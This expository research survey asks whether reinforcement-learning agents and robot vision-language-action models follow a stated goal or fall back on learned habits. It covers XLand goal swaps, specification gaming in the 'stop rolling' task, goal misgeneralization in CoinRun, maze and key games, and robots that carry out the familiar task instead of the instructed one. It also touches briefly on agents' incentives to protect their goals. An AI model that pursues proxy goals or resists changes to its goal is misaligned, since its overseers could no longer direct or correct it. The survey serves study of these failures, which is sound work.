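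The researchers compared this agent with one playing the same game whose internal state they reset when the goal changed. The reset agent had no memory of the first minute and treated the new goal as the start of an episode. They also ran an agent that acted at random. The agent that kept its memory scored almost exactly the same as the reset agent, and the researchers concluded that the agent was robust to changes of goal.

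This case resembles the earlier example of a household robot that carries a cup to the sink when its owner asks for it on the shelf. The XLand agent did what that robot should do and followed the new goal. It could not have found the new goal through trial and error, because it saw no reward, and it could not have learned from practice that goals change mid-episode. Its behaviour after the swap must have come from reading the new goal input, and any pull from the old goal was too weak to reduce its performance much.

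The old goal could still have influenced the agent briefly after the swap. Steps pass at 7.5 per second, so an agent that spent four more seconds on its old goal would lose about 30 of the 900 scored steps, or roughly 3 per cent of the maximum. Such a delay would be hard to see in an average over 500 tasks. Keeping the memory may also have helped, since after a minute of exploration it contains some information about where things are. That small benefit could cancel a small loss from lingering on the old goal, and the two scores would still match. Recording where the agent went in the first seconds after each swap would have separated these effects.

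The new goal also did not have to conflict with the old one. An agent told first to hold a purple sphere and then to be near a yellow cube can satisfy both goals by carrying the sphere to the cube. A stricter test would have replaced each goal with its negation, so that the agent had to undo what it had just done.

Stooke and colleagues put the goal after the memory to save computation, so the network can compute what it would do under another goal without replaying the whole episode with that goal. This forces the network to keep its record of the world separate from its reasoning about the goal. They say that the arrangement is "arguably" also why the agent adapts easily when its goal is changed. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report the same swap for a more conventional agent, whose memory takes in the goal at every step.

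If they are right, the result generalizes less to other trained agents than it first seems to. This agent's memory never held the old formula, so once the input changed, the only traces of the old goal were indirect, such as where the agent was standing and what it had seen on the way there. An agent that has nowhere to store its old goal can't easily keep pursuing it. The result is good evidence that a designer can build an agent that responds to a new goal as readily as a chatbot does to a new request, but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces such agents by default.

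The test also gave the agent no opportunity to resist, because the researchers changed the goal from outside and nothing in the game world could have blocked or delayed the change. The agent had no reason to expect a change either, so the incentives for goal protection that Everitt and colleagues analysed did not apply. The goals were about as simple as XLand allows, and much simpler than the chained instructions that DeepMind's later game agent SIMA 2 accepts.

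### When the reward paid for undoing the goal

For part of their training history, XLand agents had a goal input that did not match their reward. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the best agent of the generation before. The first two generations used a scheme called self reward-play. It rewarded the agent for making its goal true, then for making it false again, then for making it true once more, without resetting the world in between. The reward was the change in the ordinary reward from one step to the next:

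r′ₜ = | rₜ − rₜ₋₁ |

Suppose the goal is "hold the yellow cube". An agent that picks up the cube at step 100 and keeps it until step 900 collects 801 points of ordinary reward, but only 1 point under self reward-play. If it alternates between picking up and dropping the cube every ten steps from step 100 onwards, it collects about 400 points of ordinary reward and 81 under self reward-play. Self reward-play also set the discount to zero whenever the goal switched between met and unmet. Rewards after the next switch therefore did not count towards the value of the current action, so the agent learned only to bring about that switch as soon as possible.

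The researchers describe this as the agent playing against itself, with one side trying to satisfy the goal and the other its negation. But the goal input stayed the same throughout each episode, so it was still "hold the yellow cube" when the agent earned its next point by dropping the cube. For these agents, the goal input worked less as an instruction than as a label for the condition they were rewarded for switching between true and false.

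Self reward-play was meant to encourage exploration. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that disturbs the world may lose a reward it is already getting but cannot see, so it learns to leave things alone. Self reward-play rewards it for continuing to interfere. In one comparison, agents trained with the full early method earned at least some reward on 84 per cent of tasks after 16 billion steps. Removing self reward-play lowered this figure considerably, and when the researchers also removed the system that chose tasks of suitable difficulty, the agents learned nothing meaningful.

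The second generation's scores suggest that its agents knew how to reach a goal but had little reason to stay there. They earned some reward on 91 per cent of test tasks. To measure competence, the researchers divided each score by the best score that a mixture of their trained agents had achieved on the same goal. The second generation scored 79 per cent on the median task but only 23 per cent at the tenth percentile, which reflects performance on harder tasks. The researchers used the ordinary reward from the third generation on, and these agents quickly did better. By the fifth generation, the median had risen to 112 per cent and the tenth percentile to 82 per cent. Later generations also had more training, so the change of reward does not explain all of the improvement.

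For the first four billion steps, training pushed each new agent to imitate its teacher from the previous generation, but the researchers switched this pressure off at moments that followed a reward. A third-generation agent therefore copied how its teacher reached a goal without directly copying how it left one. This kept the teacher's habit of undoing its own success from passing directly to its successors, which probably limited the damage. The researchers said they made this choice because they wanted help with exploration rather than a replica of the teacher.

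Self reward-play shows that a goal input has no fixed effect on behaviour, because the same formula led to different behaviour depending on what training had rewarded when the formula was present. This fits the view of Colas and colleagues that a goal gets part of its meaning from the policy. Self reward-play also slightly complicates the claim that nothing prepared the agents for a change of goal. Over two generations, their predecessors learned to abandon a goal as soon as they had satisfied it. Some of that flexibility may have survived, although this training gave no practice in reading a new formula.

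### What the formula left open

Agents trained on the ordinary reward could still satisfy a goal in ways its author would not have wanted. In a task called "stop rolling", a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope with a red floor at the bottom. The agent earns reward while the sphere is not touching the red floor and the agent is not holding it. The final agent of the fourth generation repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it. Its reward was 0 while it held the sphere and 1 while the sphere was falling, since the sphere was then neither held nor touching the red floor.

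The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and used its own body to block the sphere's way down. The agent often trapped the sphere against a wall, then stood still and collected reward for the rest of the episode.

In the first behaviour, the agent's instruction and reward agreed exactly, so it was not following one instead of the other. A sphere that nobody is holding satisfies the formula for as long as it falls. The agent missed the idea expressed by the name "stop rolling", which was never part of its input. Dropping the sphere was also a poor way to earn reward, because the agent spent most of its time lifting. The fifth-generation agent therefore did better by both the formula and the idea behind it. Since the wording of a goal and the check on it are the same thing in XLand, anything the goal's author forgets to write down is missing from both.

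When a goal leaves a choice open, habits from training can settle it. In one experiment, the agent's goal was to put either a purple sphere or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while another player wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away. The researchers compared 13 versions of the fifth-generation agent saved at different points in training. Later versions more often chose the purple sphere and so avoided the other player, even though this did not necessarily earn more reward on average. They had picked up this tendency in other games.

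Habits from training could also keep agents from reaching their goal. In some hand-made tasks, the agent had to get near an object on the far side of a chasm, which required building a ramp. The training worlds never contained a place the agent could not escape, and the agents fell into the chasm and stayed there. Stooke and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. The goal input was clear and the agents seem to have acted on it, but in a way that was safe only in their training worlds.

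A new formula also cannot give the agent a skill it did not learn in training. In a task called "make follow", the other player follows the agent, which has to lead it onto a certain floor. The agent received an accurate formula for this goal but never earned any reward. It succeeded consistently after another 100 million steps of training on an easier version, which took about 30 minutes of computing.

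None of these tasks tested whether a new goal could override a habit tied to a particular scene, such as always putting the mug in the dishwasher. XLand's training made such habits unlikely because its worlds and goals varied so much that the agent could rarely tell what to do from the picture alone.

### Later agents in XLand

Much later work under the XLand name studies how quickly an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar task, rather than how it responds when its goal changes. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin et al., 2023) recreates XLand's combination of goals and rules in a simple grid world that runs at millions of steps per second. The goal and rules are hidden from the agent, which has to discover by acting what earns reward, so there is no stated goal that an experimenter could replace. *XLand-100B* (2024) built a large dataset on this grid world for training agents that learn from the history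 of an episode, and *ARM-FM* (2025) used 1,000 of its tasks to test how well a method for generating rewards carries over to new situations.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), DeepMind's own follow-up, is closer to the original experiment. It describes an agent called AdA, trained in an extended XLand with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. This version adds rules that make objects vanish or turn into others when they meet, and some of these rules may be hidden. During training, AdA gets up to six attempts at the same task. The world resets between attempts but the agent's memory does not, so it can experiment early and use the results later. On new tasks it adapts within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without any change to its weights. It can also improve after being shown a first-person demonstration, which the team compares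 to prompting a language model.

AdA differs from the 2021 agent in the two ways that matter most when its goal changes. At every step, its goal and the reward it has just received go into its memory along with the images. Stooke and colleagues' explanation for their result would therefore not cover AdA, whose memory could hold both its old goal and a record of what earned reward under it. Because each training episode repeats a single task, AdA is also rewarded for relying on that record.

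This would make AdA a better subject for the experiment than the agents DeepMind tested in 2021. An experimenter could change the formula after several successful attempts but keep rewarding the old goal. As with the two doors, an obedient agent would pursue the new goal even though it lost reward by doing so, while an agent that aims at reward would soon return to the old goal.

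## Which wins in small reinforcement learning agents, the stated goal or the learned habit?

Experiments on learned habits usually lack the variety of XLand's training. During training, some feature of the scene, such as the right-hand end of a level, perfectly predicts the reward. When the experimenters then break this link, small agents mostly keep following the feature. Stating the goal in words helps little if the agents never needed the words to earn reward during training.

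### Habits without a stated goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained fixed-reward agents on modified video games in one of the best-known studies, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in the 100,000 training levels. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

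An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

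Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

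A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. A prompted agent can show a milder form of this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a key with no door to open still systematically influenced a language-model agent in a grid world.

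To test whether the CoinRun agent had learned to move right or to reach the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic had trained together on the same reward but learned different substitutes for the coin.

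It is hard to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, matching the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces this preference in a simpler environment, but also reports that about 1 agent in 500 learned to solve the task differently.

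In more recent experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in small mazes. Twelve had a single goal object, and the other 96 then trained on a second goal, which in a few cases was the same object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents had never faced such a choice in training, but their choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back.

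The agents trained in two stages kept some attraction to features of their first goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, training strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. None of these agents had a goal input, so only retraining could give them a new goal. The XLand agents needed only a new formula, and they showed no clear trace of the previous goal.

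### Adding the goal as a sentence

Telling an agent its goal does not reliably prevent the CoinRun failure. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) tested InstructRL, a policy that used a pretrained model of images and text to process the screen and the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin." It learned by imitating 500 runs by an expert agent, all in levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy often failed to collect it. The policy never trained on a reward, so the habit must have come from the demonstrations.

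This is a weak test of whether instructions work in general, because the sentence was the same in every CoinRun demonstration. An input that never changes can't help a network predict the next action, so the imitation training didn't teach the policy to use it. The sentence could only have worked if the pretrained model's knowledge of the word "coin" happened to steer the policy towards coins.

Kim and colleagues did better by turning the sentence into a measurement. Their method works as follows.

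1. CLIP, a pretrained model that can compare images with text, measures how closely the current screen matches the sentence. This similarity serves as the reward for that step.
2. For each moment in a demonstration, the researchers add up the rewards from there to the end.
3. A policy learns to reproduce the expert's action from the recent screens and this remaining total.
4. In a new level, the researchers set a high target for the total, and the system updates it at every step with the reward it has just measured.

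The sentence affects the new policy only through the reward. InstructRL receives the same encoded sentence at every step, whereas the measured reward tends to rise as the agent gets closer to the coin, wherever the coin is. The new policy still learns by imitation, with the reward as one of its inputs, so training does not maximise the reward.

The researchers scored each policy as a percentage of the success rate of an expert trained on the test levels. In CoinRun with the coin moved, the new policy scored 63.32 per cent, or 72.36 per cent after they adapted CLIP to images from the game. Both versions did significantly better than InstructRL. In the two mazes, the adapted version scored only 36.13 and 40.95 per cent. The CoinRun scores also seem less impressive given that a program blind to the coin scored 55.50 per cent in work by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues. The two scales differ,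 but accidental successes probably account for much of any score in the sixties.

The same caution applies when the instruction is new. In one test, the researchers replaced the coin with a blue gem and changed the sentence to match. InstructRL scored 63.99 per cent, and the adapted version of the new method scored 79.06 per cent. InstructRL may have understood the new sentence, or may just have been running to the right and bumping into gems. A maze containing a red diagonal line, a red straight line and a yellow gem was harder to solve by accident. When told to collect the red diagonal line, InstructRL scored 21.21 per cent and the new method 38.38 per cent.

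Showing InstructRL a picture of the goal from the test level did not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues found that this version did worse than their method in all three of the original games, whereas a policy that received a running measure of similarity to the picture did about as well as their method. The benefit therefore seems to come from measuring progress, whether the goal is a sentence or a picture. But the measurement has to be good. In a simulated task of picking up a cup from an unfamiliar part of a table, the method raised the success rate from 20.37 to 50.93 per cent with the adapted CLIP, but hardly changed it with the original one.

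A person can also state the goal by choosing between rewards. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues propose an agent that explores some of the new CoinRun levels without receiving any reward and forms two guesses about what training had rewarded, getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end. It shows a person one image for each guess, and the person picks the coin. After 100,000 more training steps on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A version that pursued both guesses without asking got it in 65.42 per cent, so the person's choice added about six percentage points. The method is proprietary, and its developers ran the test. It also gives the agent practice in the new levels, which the original CoinRun agent never had. The person's answer acts as part of the reward here, because it changes the agent's weights.

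### What it costs to ignore an instruction

In the two-door task, an agent that always chose red lost little reward if the instruction nearly always named the red door. An agent can also lose little by following a cue in the scene instead of the instruction. If the named door is also the nearest door in 95 per cent of training episodes, always taking the nearest door earns an average reward of 0.95, compared with 1 for following the instruction.

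An agent in the habit of taking the nearest door may also rarely discover the reward it misses by doing so. Suppose it still tries the other door in 2 per cent of episodes, or about 20 times in 1,000 episodes. On average, 19 of those attempts fail because the named door was the nearest one, and one succeeds. Until the network can use the words to distinguish that one episode from the other 19, training will make the agent less likely to try the farther door.

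If the named door is the nearest in every training episode, an agent earns the same reward whether it follows the instruction or just goes to the nearest door. The nearest-door policy is probably easier to learn, since distance is visible on the screen, while a new network must first learn which words refer to which doors. If the experimenter always names the farther door after training, the policy that follows instructions still earns 1 and the nearest-door policy earns 0.

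Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this point. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible at the substitute goal and still do badly at the true one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be how far a policy may fall short of the best average return and still count as good enough, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If

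α ≤ ε,

then some policy that counts as good enough pursues the substitute goal perfectly after training, at the expense of the true one. If a share β of the later levels are distinguishing, and the substitute can cost more than C on each, this policy can fall short by more than βC on average. In the door example, α is 0.05, so training that settles for an average of 0.95 may produce the nearest-door policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. It does not say how often real training will find such a policy, which depends on the network and the learning method.

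A goal input may also cover only some of the goals an agent could pursue. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which the experimenter could specify some goals explicitly but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment determined the choice, acting as a second, unofficial goal input.

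Suppose an instruction can name a door but can't specify whether to collect coins on the way. If coins gave a reward mostly in brightly lit rooms, the agent might learn to collect coins in bright rooms and go straight to the door in dark ones. An experimenter who tested it only in dark rooms would conclude that it followed instructions. This behavior resembles the "if-else compromises" that the AI Futures contributors thought so likely in a future language-model agent. An average success rate can also hide a policy that follows instructions almost perfectly in some scenes and hardly at all in others.

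### Training on the levels that separate the goals

If too few training levels distinguish the true goal from its substitute, the designer can add more. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was not in its usual place. But they knew what the substitute was, and a designer who does not know this needs a way to find the right levels automatically.

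Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using regret, which is the gap between the best return anyone could get on a level and the return the agent actually gets:

regret(π, level) = best possible return − return of π

The nearest-door policy has a regret of 0 when the named door is the nearest and 1 when it isn't. Its average regret over the original mix of episodes is only 0.05. An adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret would present only episodes in which the named door is farther away, so the policy's regret would be 1. A policy that follows the instruction has no regret in either kind of episode. Minimax regret means training the agent to minimize its worst-case regret. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best possible return on any later mix of the same levels.

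They tested the idea in three grid worlds. The substitutes for the true goal were going to the corner where the cheese usually lay, going to a dish on which it usually lay, and collecting keys that were useful only for opening chests. They drew between 0.001 and 10 per cent of levels from a generator of levels that distinguished the true goal from its substitute, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. Ordinary training sampled levels in the chosen proportion. One regret-based method stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. Another, ACCEL, also made small edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones.

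With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the substitute until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. These thresholds suggest that the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun can't be relied on in other games. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL did best when the researchers calculated the exact highest possible return for each level. It then resisted goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

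The remedy failed when distinguishing levels were very rare or absent, mainly because the adversary had few or none to select and the edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL sometimes succeeded even when there were no distinguishing levels at the start.

The other failure came from estimating regret. Outside a toy world, the best possible return is usually impossible to compute, so a practical version of the method used the highest return achieved so far on each level. In the key game, an agent rarely does well by chance on a level with few chests. The highest return so far was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too small, and the adversary too rarely chose the levels that mattered. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

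Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels the adversary finds, but a designer who never thought about those levels may have got the reward wrong there. None of their agents had a goal input, though the mathematics could handle one by treating the instruction as part of the level. The adversary would then search for combinations of scene and instruction that expose a habit, such as a familiar room with an unfamiliar request.

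### New instructions and the word "not"

Agents learn to use words when they can't earn the reward without them. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) placed an agent in a simulated room with two objects at random positions. The instruction might be "find a toothbrush" or "lift a helicopter", and only the named object gave a reward. In training, the agent had to find every object but lift only some of them. When later told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90 per cent accuracy, although it had only lifted those objects before. It was combining familiar words in new ways, which it could not have done with a separate habit for each instruction.

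This ability depended on details of training unrelated to the meaning of the instructions. With only ten objects in total, accuracy on new "put" instructions was 63 per cent in the three-dimensional room and 40 per cent in a flat grid world seen from above. Centring the grid view on the agent raised the grid-world accuracy to 60 per cent.

Negation was much harder. For "find a not box", the agent had to find the object that wasn't a box. Hill and colleagues trained it on ordinary instructions for all the objects and negated instructions for some of them, then tested it on the negations it had not seen. There were two objects to choose from, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

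| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on trained instructions | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After training on six negated words, the agent was tested on other negated words and went to the object it should have avoided more than half the time. Its score in training was perfect, so the problem did not show up there. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for the other objects in the negated training set, rather than learning how "not" changes the meaning of any word that follows. For words outside that set, training had only rewarded going to the named object, and that habit probably prevailed.

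More examples helped, but their number may not be the whole explanation. *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports good results on new negations after training on only 20 negated instructions. It attributes the weaker earlier results to overfitting, in which the network fits its training examples so closely that it treats "not" as part of an object's name.

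The same work tests whether agents that seem to follow instructions containing "or" actually do. Some of its new instructions point to the right object and others deliberately point to the wrong one. An agent that understands how the parts of an instruction combine should do well on the first kind and badly on the second. If it reaches the right object even when the instruction points to the wrong one, something other than the instruction is guiding it.

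## Do instructed robots follow the words or the familiar scene?

Hill and colleagues' agents learned to use words because they could not earn their reward otherwise. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn by imitation and never receive a reward, so the habits that compete with a new instruction come from the demonstrations. (Some developers later fine-tune VLAs on a reward, which raises separate problems.) In simulated tests, robots given an unfamiliar instruction mostly fall back on learned behavior. Some carry out the task that usually goes with the scene. Others respond to the words but reach for the place where the named object was in the demonstrations.

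### How a VLA learns to move

Developers usually build a VLA in three stages.

1. They start with a model pretrained on images and text, which can already describe a picture or locate a named object in it. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, starts from a model called PaliGemma.
2. They train it on a large collection of robot demonstrations that covers many tasks.
3. They fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

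The model also needs a way to produce movements. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, added 128 new tokens to PaliGemma's vocabulary to represent ranges of movement values, so their model outputs a movement much as it would output a word. π0 and its successor π0.5 use flow matching instead. During training, this method blends a demonstrated movement a with random noise a₀ in varying proportions t:

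a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a

The network sees the blend a_t, the camera images s and the instruction ℓ, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. Its error is

‖v(a_t, t, s, ℓ) − (a − a₀)‖²

where v is its prediction. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it has a short sequence of movements.

Nothing in this error measures whether the movement satisfies the instruction, so a network that reproduces the demonstration from the images alone does as well as one that read the sentence. *LangForce* puts a limit on what the words can contribute:

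I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image. The left side is the information that the instruction and the movement share once the image is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given only the image. If ten instructions are equally common in one scene, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the limit is zero, and the network gains nothing by using the words there.

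### When the instruction is missing

Much of the research on this problem uses LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In its Spatial, Object and Long suites, the task can usually be identified from the scene alone. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so they can be told apart only by the instruction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions.

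In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took models already fine-tuned on LIBERO by their developers and removed the instruction at test time. *LangForce* reports a related experiment in which a standard VLA received no instructions in training or at test time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
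| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed at test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Removed at test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| Standard VLA in *LangForce* | Present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Standard VLA in *LangForce* | Absent from training and test | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |

Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 69.1 per cent over the four suites and π0.5 averaged 51.7 per cent. All three models scored about 10 per cent in the Goal suite, which is what a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. High scores in the other suites are therefore weak evidence that a model uses its instructions.

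Removing the instruction only at test time makes the result hard to interpret, because a model that always received a sentence in fine-tuning may behave oddly when the sentence is blank. π0 averaged only 18.5 per cent without instructions, either because it relied on the words or because the blank input disrupted its behaviour. The model trained without instructions avoids this problem, so its scores show how well a robot can do from the picture alone. A model trained this way also performed nearly as well as the full model on the household tasks mentioned earlier.

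The shortcut is hard to spot during training. On two large collections of real robot demonstrations, the model without instructions reached an error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. But *LangForce* reports that this model almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different from the training data.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a robot trained to put salad dressing in a basket, which did so when its instruction was "xxx". When the researchers took the bottle away, the robot closed its gripper on empty air, and when they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. The response to "xxx" is weak evidence of disobedience, however, because "xxx" doesn't specify a different task, and a robot that has to guess might reasonably do the usual one.

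### A different task in the same scene

A stricter test gives the robot a counterfactual instruction, like the earlier command to put the mug on the table. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF for this purpose. It keeps LIBERO's layouts and has four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks involving objects that were only part of the background in training.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that ask for a different object from the usual one.
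- CF-Long has 10 tasks with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that never appeared in fine-tuning.

The researchers ran each task 50 times and recorded two things. The grounding rate is how often the gripper touched the named object, and the success rate is how often the robot finished the task. A robot that reaches for the right mug and drops it has a grounding success but a task failure. They also recorded how often the robot touched the old task's object or completed the old task. These are the averages over the four suites, in per cent:

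| Model | Touched the named object | Finished the new task | Touched the old object | Finished the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

π0.5 was more than four times as likely to finish the task nobody had asked for as the one in its instruction. Like loading the mug into the dishwasher, this counts as reward-like behaviour.

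A low success rate could also mean that the robot doesn't know how to do the new task. To check, Fang and colleagues repeated the CF-Spatial tasks with the same instructions but removed the old task's object from the scene. Averaged over the three models, the grounding rate rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent and the success rate rose from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent. π0.5 went from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent.

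The robots used the same model weights with and without the familiar object, so they already had the skill for many of the tasks they had failed. For π0.5, about 30 percentage points of failure came from the presence of the familiar object, though a little of that may be because removing an object leaves less clutter to avoid. The remaining failures are harder to attribute to ignoring the instruction. With the familiar object gone, π0 touched the named object in 92.7 per cent of trials but finished the task in only 51.1 per cent, so most of its remaining failures came from handling the right object badly.

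Fang and colleagues found the same habits in a real robot arm running π0.5. In each scene, they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two alternatives. One scene had three identical white cups in a row, and all 20 demonstrations showed the arm picking up the middle one. When told to pick up the left cup, the robot reached for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials and picked it up in all 8. When told to pick up the right cup, it reached for the middle one in 7.

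Longer tasks gave robots more chances to follow a learned habit instead of the instruction. One robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction reversed the order, the robot often still started with the apple. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot frequently went on to add the banana.

### Words that lead to an old place

Some VLAs respond to a new instruction but don't use it to find the object in front of them. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a scene shortcut, in which the arm makes the usual movement for that scene, from an instruction shortcut, in which the arm responds to the words by moving to a remembered place.

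An invented example shows how to tell whether a robot follows the words or the familiar scene. In training, the robot fetches butter from the left of the table in one scene and soup from the right of the table in another. The soup is also at the front of the butter scene, but nobody asks for it there.

| Situation | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Finding the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
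| Training scene, "fetch the butter" | Left | Left | Left |
| Butter moved to the back, "fetch the butter" | Left | Left | Back |
| Butter scene unchanged, "fetch the soup" | Left | Right | Front |

All three policies behave the same way in training. Moving the butter shows whether the robot looks for it, but doesn't distinguish between the two shortcuts. Only a new request in the familiar scene makes all three behave differently from one another.

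Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on six VLAs, using five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed, since this shows where the robot was heading even if it failed to lift anything. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of the models went to the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 trials. π0.5 went to the old place in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42.

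When the researchers kept the scene and changed the request, three models usually went to the place of the scene's usual task. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA did so in all 100 trials each, and SmolVLA in 167 of 200. The three π models usually went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene, π0 in 197 of 200 trials, π0-FAST in 191, and π0.5 in 157. Only π0.5 ever closed its gripper on the requested object, and it did so twice.

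Both shortcuts can exist because either cue is enough to reproduce the demonstrations. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) write this as H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0, meaning that either the instruction ℓ or the scene s almost always identifies the task T. The Goal suite is the exception, because its tasks share a scene. As with the coin at the end of the level, training doesn't determine which of several matching cues a network will use. It is unclear why the π models came to rely on the words and the other three on the scene.

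The same model can also use both the words and the scene. π0.5 went to the scene's usual place in 36 of the 200 trials with a new request, and with no instruction at all it could still do about half of LIBERO's tasks. It seems to rely on a familiar word when it has one and on the scene otherwise.

This is still somewhat at odds with LIBERO-CF, where π0.5 touched the old task's object in 68.8 per cent of trials in CF-Object. LIBERO's scene layouts may partly explain the difference. In the Object suite, the requested object always stands in one of two places. If the butter and the soup both stood on the left in their own training scenes, a robot told to fetch the soup in the butter scene will go left because of the word "soup" and pick up the butter. LIBERO-CF counts this as doing the old task, although the robot was responding to the new instruction. Zhang and colleagues used requests where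 the two objects had stood in different places in their training scenes.

The instruction shortcut also complicates the contrast between rewards and prompts. The words only determine which learned behavior the robot repeats, but the robot still looks prompt-like because new words change what it does.

### What happens inside the robot

Chen and colleagues examined what π0.5 did when it failed. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials and compared the robot's movement with its trained tasks. In 69 per cent of the trials, the robot repeated a familiar behaviour. This was usually the scene's original task, sometimes another trained task and occasionally a mixture. For example, when told to put a plate on a cabinet, it neatly put a bowl there instead. The robot did what the changed task required, or nearly did, in 27 per cent of the trials, and moved incoherently in only 4 per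 cent.

The robot was still using its cameras, not blindly replaying a recording. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. The gripper adjusted to the shift every time, but it reached for whichever object now stood near the familiar place, not the one named in the instruction.

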